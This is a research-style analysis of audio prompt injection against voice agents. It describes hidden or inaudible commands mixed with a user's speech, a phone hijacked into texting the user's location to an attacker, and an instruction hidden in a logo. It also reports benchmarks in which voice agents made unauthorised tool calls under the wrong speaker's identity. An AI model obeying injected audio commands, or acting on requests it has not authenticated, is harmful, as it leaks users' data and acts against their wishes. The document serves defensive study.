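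In one physical test, a loudspeaker half a metre from the device played the mixed audio from different angles. The average success rate was 69 percent from straight ahead and 28 percent from the side. The 69 percent average is higher than the 49.4 percent average for mixed files, which suggests the two tests used different models or commands. The loudspeaker also seems to have played both voices, so the user's voice would have faded along with the attacker's, whereas a real user would usually stay close to the phone.

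The researchers also tried a foreign-language command on three unnamed models from two, three, four and five metres away. It worked in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance, but they report only one outcome for each.

The most realistic test used a commercial Doubao AI smartphone and 20 volunteers from the researchers' laboratory. Each volunteer asked for the weather and a travel route while the attack played, without knowing when it would come or what form it would take. Inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the attacker's command about 60 percent of the time. These attacks required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, and the attacker had to be nearby. In a separate demonstration, the phone shared the user's live location and texted the link to the attacker.

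### One meeting, two set-ups

A split agent, such as CaMeL, protects the user by writing its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Nikolaou and colleagues call the planner's input the "trusted user query". Whether a spoken request can be trusted depends on how it reaches the agent.

Suppose a user wants a summary of a meeting, and an attacker wants the agent to email the user's calendar to a stranger. In the first set-up, the user types "summarise this meeting" and attaches a recording in which the attacker's command is audible. The planner receives only the typed words and writes a plan that opens the file, has the reader summarise it and displays the summary. The command may affect the reader's output, but the plan has no step that opens the calendar or sends an email. This is also true if the attacker hides the command in the sound, as AudioHijack does.

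The attacker can still corrupt the summary, for example by adding a decision that nobody made. If the user had also asked the agent to send the summary to the team, the team would receive the false decision.

In the second set-up, the user says "summarise this meeting" aloud in the meeting room, and the attacker's command plays at the same moment. The planner now receives

$$P = \text{Planner}\big(R(x_{\text{user}} + \lambda\, x_{\text{attack}})\big)$$

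where $R$ is the speech recogniser or audio-language model. If $R$ outputs "summarise this meeting and email my calendar to this address", the planner writes a plan that does both. The agent then follows its plan exactly. Control-flow integrity holds, and the calendar still goes to the stranger.

CaMeL's tags would not help by themselves, because the stranger's address appears to come from the user. COBRA's limits have the same weakness, since its planner derives them from the request and would allow the email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns more generally that a system that derives permissions from a prompt may grant broader ones than the user intended if the prompt has been manipulated.

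Some set-ups fall between these two. A user might speak the request but attach the meeting as a file, which exposes the plan only during the few seconds when the agent is listening. A button that the user holds down while speaking limits exposure in a similar way. Neither removes the danger, because the attacks in *Piggybacking on Perception* play during those seconds.

### Agents confuse speakers without an attacker

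*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents with groups of two to seven simulated people who shared one microphone and had different permissions. Each tool checked the requester's permissions but relied on the agent to identify the requester. In one session, Gemini 3.8 Live mistook one restaurant guest for another and twice read the reservation under the wrong person's name.

Four of the agents could use tools: Grok Voice 3.0, Seeduplex 3.0, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live. Depending on the agent, 21.8 to 71.8 percent of sessions with tools included at least one tool call that the speaker had not authorised or that used the wrong identity. These are not attack success rates, because nobody was attacking the agents, but they show that a permission check gives little protection if it relies on the model to identify the speaker.

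Telling the model who is speaking may not be enough either. Lin and colleagues tested MiniCPM-o 4.5, a small open model, on tasks without tools. It succeeded 19.4 percent of the time with overlapping speech and 26.8 percent when people spoke one at a time. Adding correct labels for each speaker, addressee and request raised the rate only to 29.6 percent.

Stronger models have similar trouble. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes scenes in which one person asks for an action that only another person may approve. Gemini 3.5 Flash handled 79.2 percent of the English scenes correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76 percent. Leading models also made mistakes about who had the authority to decide when they were given clean transcripts. In other scenes, where nobody had yet addressed the assistant, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 48.2 percent of the time.

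*Still Between Us?* (2026) suggests that one reason may be that models follow the meaning of the words and overlook a change of voice. An attacker could exploit this with a command that follows naturally from the user's request.

### Checking whose voice it is

A voice agent can recover a request it can trust by passing on only the user's words. CADV tries something similar without knowing the user's voice in advance. It separates the recording into two tracks, compares the voices and transcribes the weaker track. It blocks the request if that track is loud enough, belongs to a different speaker and contains a meaningful instruction.

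CADV reduced the average attack success rate across the ten patterns from 49.4 to 13.9 percent. Some attacks remained fairly effective, including one inaudible pattern at 34 percent and the foreign-language pattern at 29 percent. In a comparison on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, warnings in the prompt were less effective than CADV, probably because the model processes them only alongside speech that is already mixed.

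False alarms depend heavily on the setting. CADV wrongly flagged at most 1.5 percent of harmless requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14 percent in a cafeteria and 35 percent in a meeting with several people talking.

An agent that has stored the user's voice could ignore other speakers, but voices sound different through another microphone or in another room. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) tested an assistant that identifies the speaker before it opens that person's stored conversations. With fixed voice profiles, it identified the right person and answered correctly 71.4 percent of the time on clean audio, but 60.2 percent when conditions changed. Methods that updated the profiles scored 70.2 to 72.4 percent under the changed conditions. The paper also reports a trade-off between giving useful answers and keeping identities separate. A profile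 that adapts too readily could absorb someone else's voice.

Voice cloning is the more serious objection. Wang and colleagues note that replayed, synthesised or converted speech can reproduce the features that speaker verification relies on. An attacker who has recordings of earlier meetings already has samples of the user's voice. *Piggybacking on Perception* acknowledges that CADV may fail against a cloned or replayed voice and leaves that test to future work.

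Some systems check for signs that a live person is speaking. Others mark synthetic speech so that a detector can recognise it, which helps only if the attacker's speech generator adds the mark. According to Wang and colleagues, such defences may need enrolled users, special hardware or particular recording conditions.

Even perfect voice verification is not enough to determine whether an agent should act on what it hears. Xu and colleagues distinguish recognising a voice from authorising an action. The agent may correctly identify a colleague who has no right to see the calendar, or it may mistake something the user says to another person for an order.

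### Confirmation the attacker cannot speak

An agent could ask the user to confirm before it does anything important. If it accepts a spoken "yes", the attacker can answer too. Requiring a tap on the phone's screen is better, because an attacker who controls only the sound in the room cannot tap the screen.

In the meeting example, ordinary software would show the action and its destination, such as "Email calendar to this address?", and wait for the user's tap. The software should take this text from the actual tool call, because a hijacked model that wrote its own description could describe the email as part of the summary.

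Some of AudioHijack's calendar attacks failed because Voxtral-Mini asked the user first. Software can require the agent to ask, regardless of what the model outputs.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 62.8 percent of the applications it examined let a tool run without any approval once someone had enabled it. The applications were mostly general AI assistants, and the study did not analyze voice agents separately.

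Users who approve dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the confirmation prompts. *Piggybacking on Perception* proposes a second confirmation when CADV raises an alarm and acknowledges that this would burden users, but it does not test whether people would notice and reject an injected command. Smart speakers have no screen and drivers should not look at one, so in those cases the agent could hold an important action until the user can approve it on a phone.

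### Limits set before anyone speaks

Fixed limits do not require the agent to know who is speaking. If a meeting assistant has no email tool, neither the user nor an attacker can make it email the calendar. The user or the developer has to set the limits in advance, because limits based on each spoken request could also allow whatever the attacker added to it.

The representative attacks in *Piggybacking on Perception* show what such limits could block. In each of the eight settings, the attacker wanted something that the user's task did not need. For example, the attacker wanted the alarm off while the user was adjusting the air conditioning, and wanted security codes forwarded while the user was adding a meeting to the calendar. A household could forbid disarming the alarm by voice, and a phone maker could require a tap before any application forwards security codes.

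Limits on tools sharply reduced attacks on text agents in Alhindi's tests, but those limits were matched to the task, which was known with certainty. A voice agent has to learn its task from the recording, so its fixed limits must allow everything the user might reasonably ask for and will therefore be looser.

In the study of Model Context Protocol applications, 77.2 percent already had settings that switch tools or servers on and off in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends going further, with limits on each tool's arguments and on how much data it returns. Limiting an email tool to the user's existing contacts would stop the stranger from receiving the calendar, even if the planner treated the request as the user's.

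As with screen agents, an attacker can still misuse a permitted action, such as a payment to a supplier the user often pays by voice. Software could accept small payments by voice and require a tap for larger ones, but an attacker could then still cause small losses. A general assistant is harder to restrict than a meeting summariser because people want it to handle email, calendars and payments in the same conversation.

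### Labels that show where content came from

Another approach, decode-time provenance binding, extends origin labels like CaMeL's to content hidden in images. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Agentic AI Defense* in October.

The attacker can send the victim an email but has no access to the model, its keys or its software. Without any optimisation, the attacker hides an instruction in the data of a company logo, where a filter that scans text does not find it. The instruction becomes text only when one of the agent's tools extracts it. The attack succeeds if the agent then exports secret data.

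The defence runs in trusted software that handles every tool call:

1. Developers list the tools that extract hidden or encoded content, including text recognition. When one of them returns a result, the software labels it untrusted and signs the label with a secret key.
2. Any later result that depends on the untrusted content gets the same label.
3. The software records which conversations untrusted content has entered. The agent cannot edit this record.
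4. Before an important action, such as sending an email, the software checks the labels and the record. It blocks the action if either shows untrusted content that no person or policy has approved.

For a result from tool $t$ with inputs $I$, the label follows this rule, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the developers' list:

$$\text{label} = \text{untrusted} \iff t \in \mathcal{D} \ \text{ or some input in } I \text{ is untrusted}$$

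All 24 test attacks succeeded without a defence. Two filters that looked for suspicious text let 15 through, while decode-time provenance binding stopped all 24. A simpler tracker with unsigned labels also stopped them all. The signatures and the separate record helped in other tests, where a compromised agent forged a label or presented a harmless one in place of the real source. The experiments used only one logo and one very small language model, but the decision to block does not depend on the model.

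The defence also blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The payment went through once the system recorded an approval for that number.

The method is easy to apply to a separate audio file, because software can label everything transcribed from the file as untrusted. In the typed version of the meeting example, the agent could display the summary but would need approval to send it to anyone.

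A live microphone is harder to secure, because the user's requests go through the same speech recogniser as everything else it picks up. If developers put the recogniser on the list of untrusted sources, the software will block every important action the user asks for aloud, but if they leave it off, the software will trust the attacker's words too. Yocam and colleagues show that an attack gets through when its source is missing from the list, and give an unregistered audio extractor as an example.

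An audio version would therefore need to label voices instead of tools. It would have to separate the speakers before their words merge into one request, label each stretch of speech separately, and keep those labels attached until the tool call. Yocam and colleagues' system labels each result as a whole, so it cannot mark only part of one as trusted. The labels would also depend on speaker verification, which raises false alarms and can be fooled by cloned voices.

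Agents that feed sound directly into an audio-language model may have no transcript to label. The software could still split planner from reader by separating the voices, giving the planner only the track it attributes to the user, and sending the rest to a reader without tools. However, an error in separating the voices could put the attacker's words in the planner's request.

### No test yet on spoken requests

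Searches of research preprints on 6 December 2026 found no experiment that applied CaMeL, COBRA or a similar privilege control to speech. The searches were few and did not cover news or company websites, so unpublished or commercial tests may exist. Wang and colleagues' October survey also describes CaMeL and least privilege only in work on other kinds of agents. They write that existing controls on actions "rarely consume acoustic provenance", or information about where a sound came from.

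*μ-Bench* comes closest because it connects voice agents to tools that check each person's permissions, but it has no attacker and lets the agent declare who is speaking. A direct test could run the AudioAgentSecurity attacks on a split agent twice, once with the user's request typed and once with the same request spoken. The difference in unauthorised actions would measure how much protection the agent loses when the request and the attack come through the same microphone.
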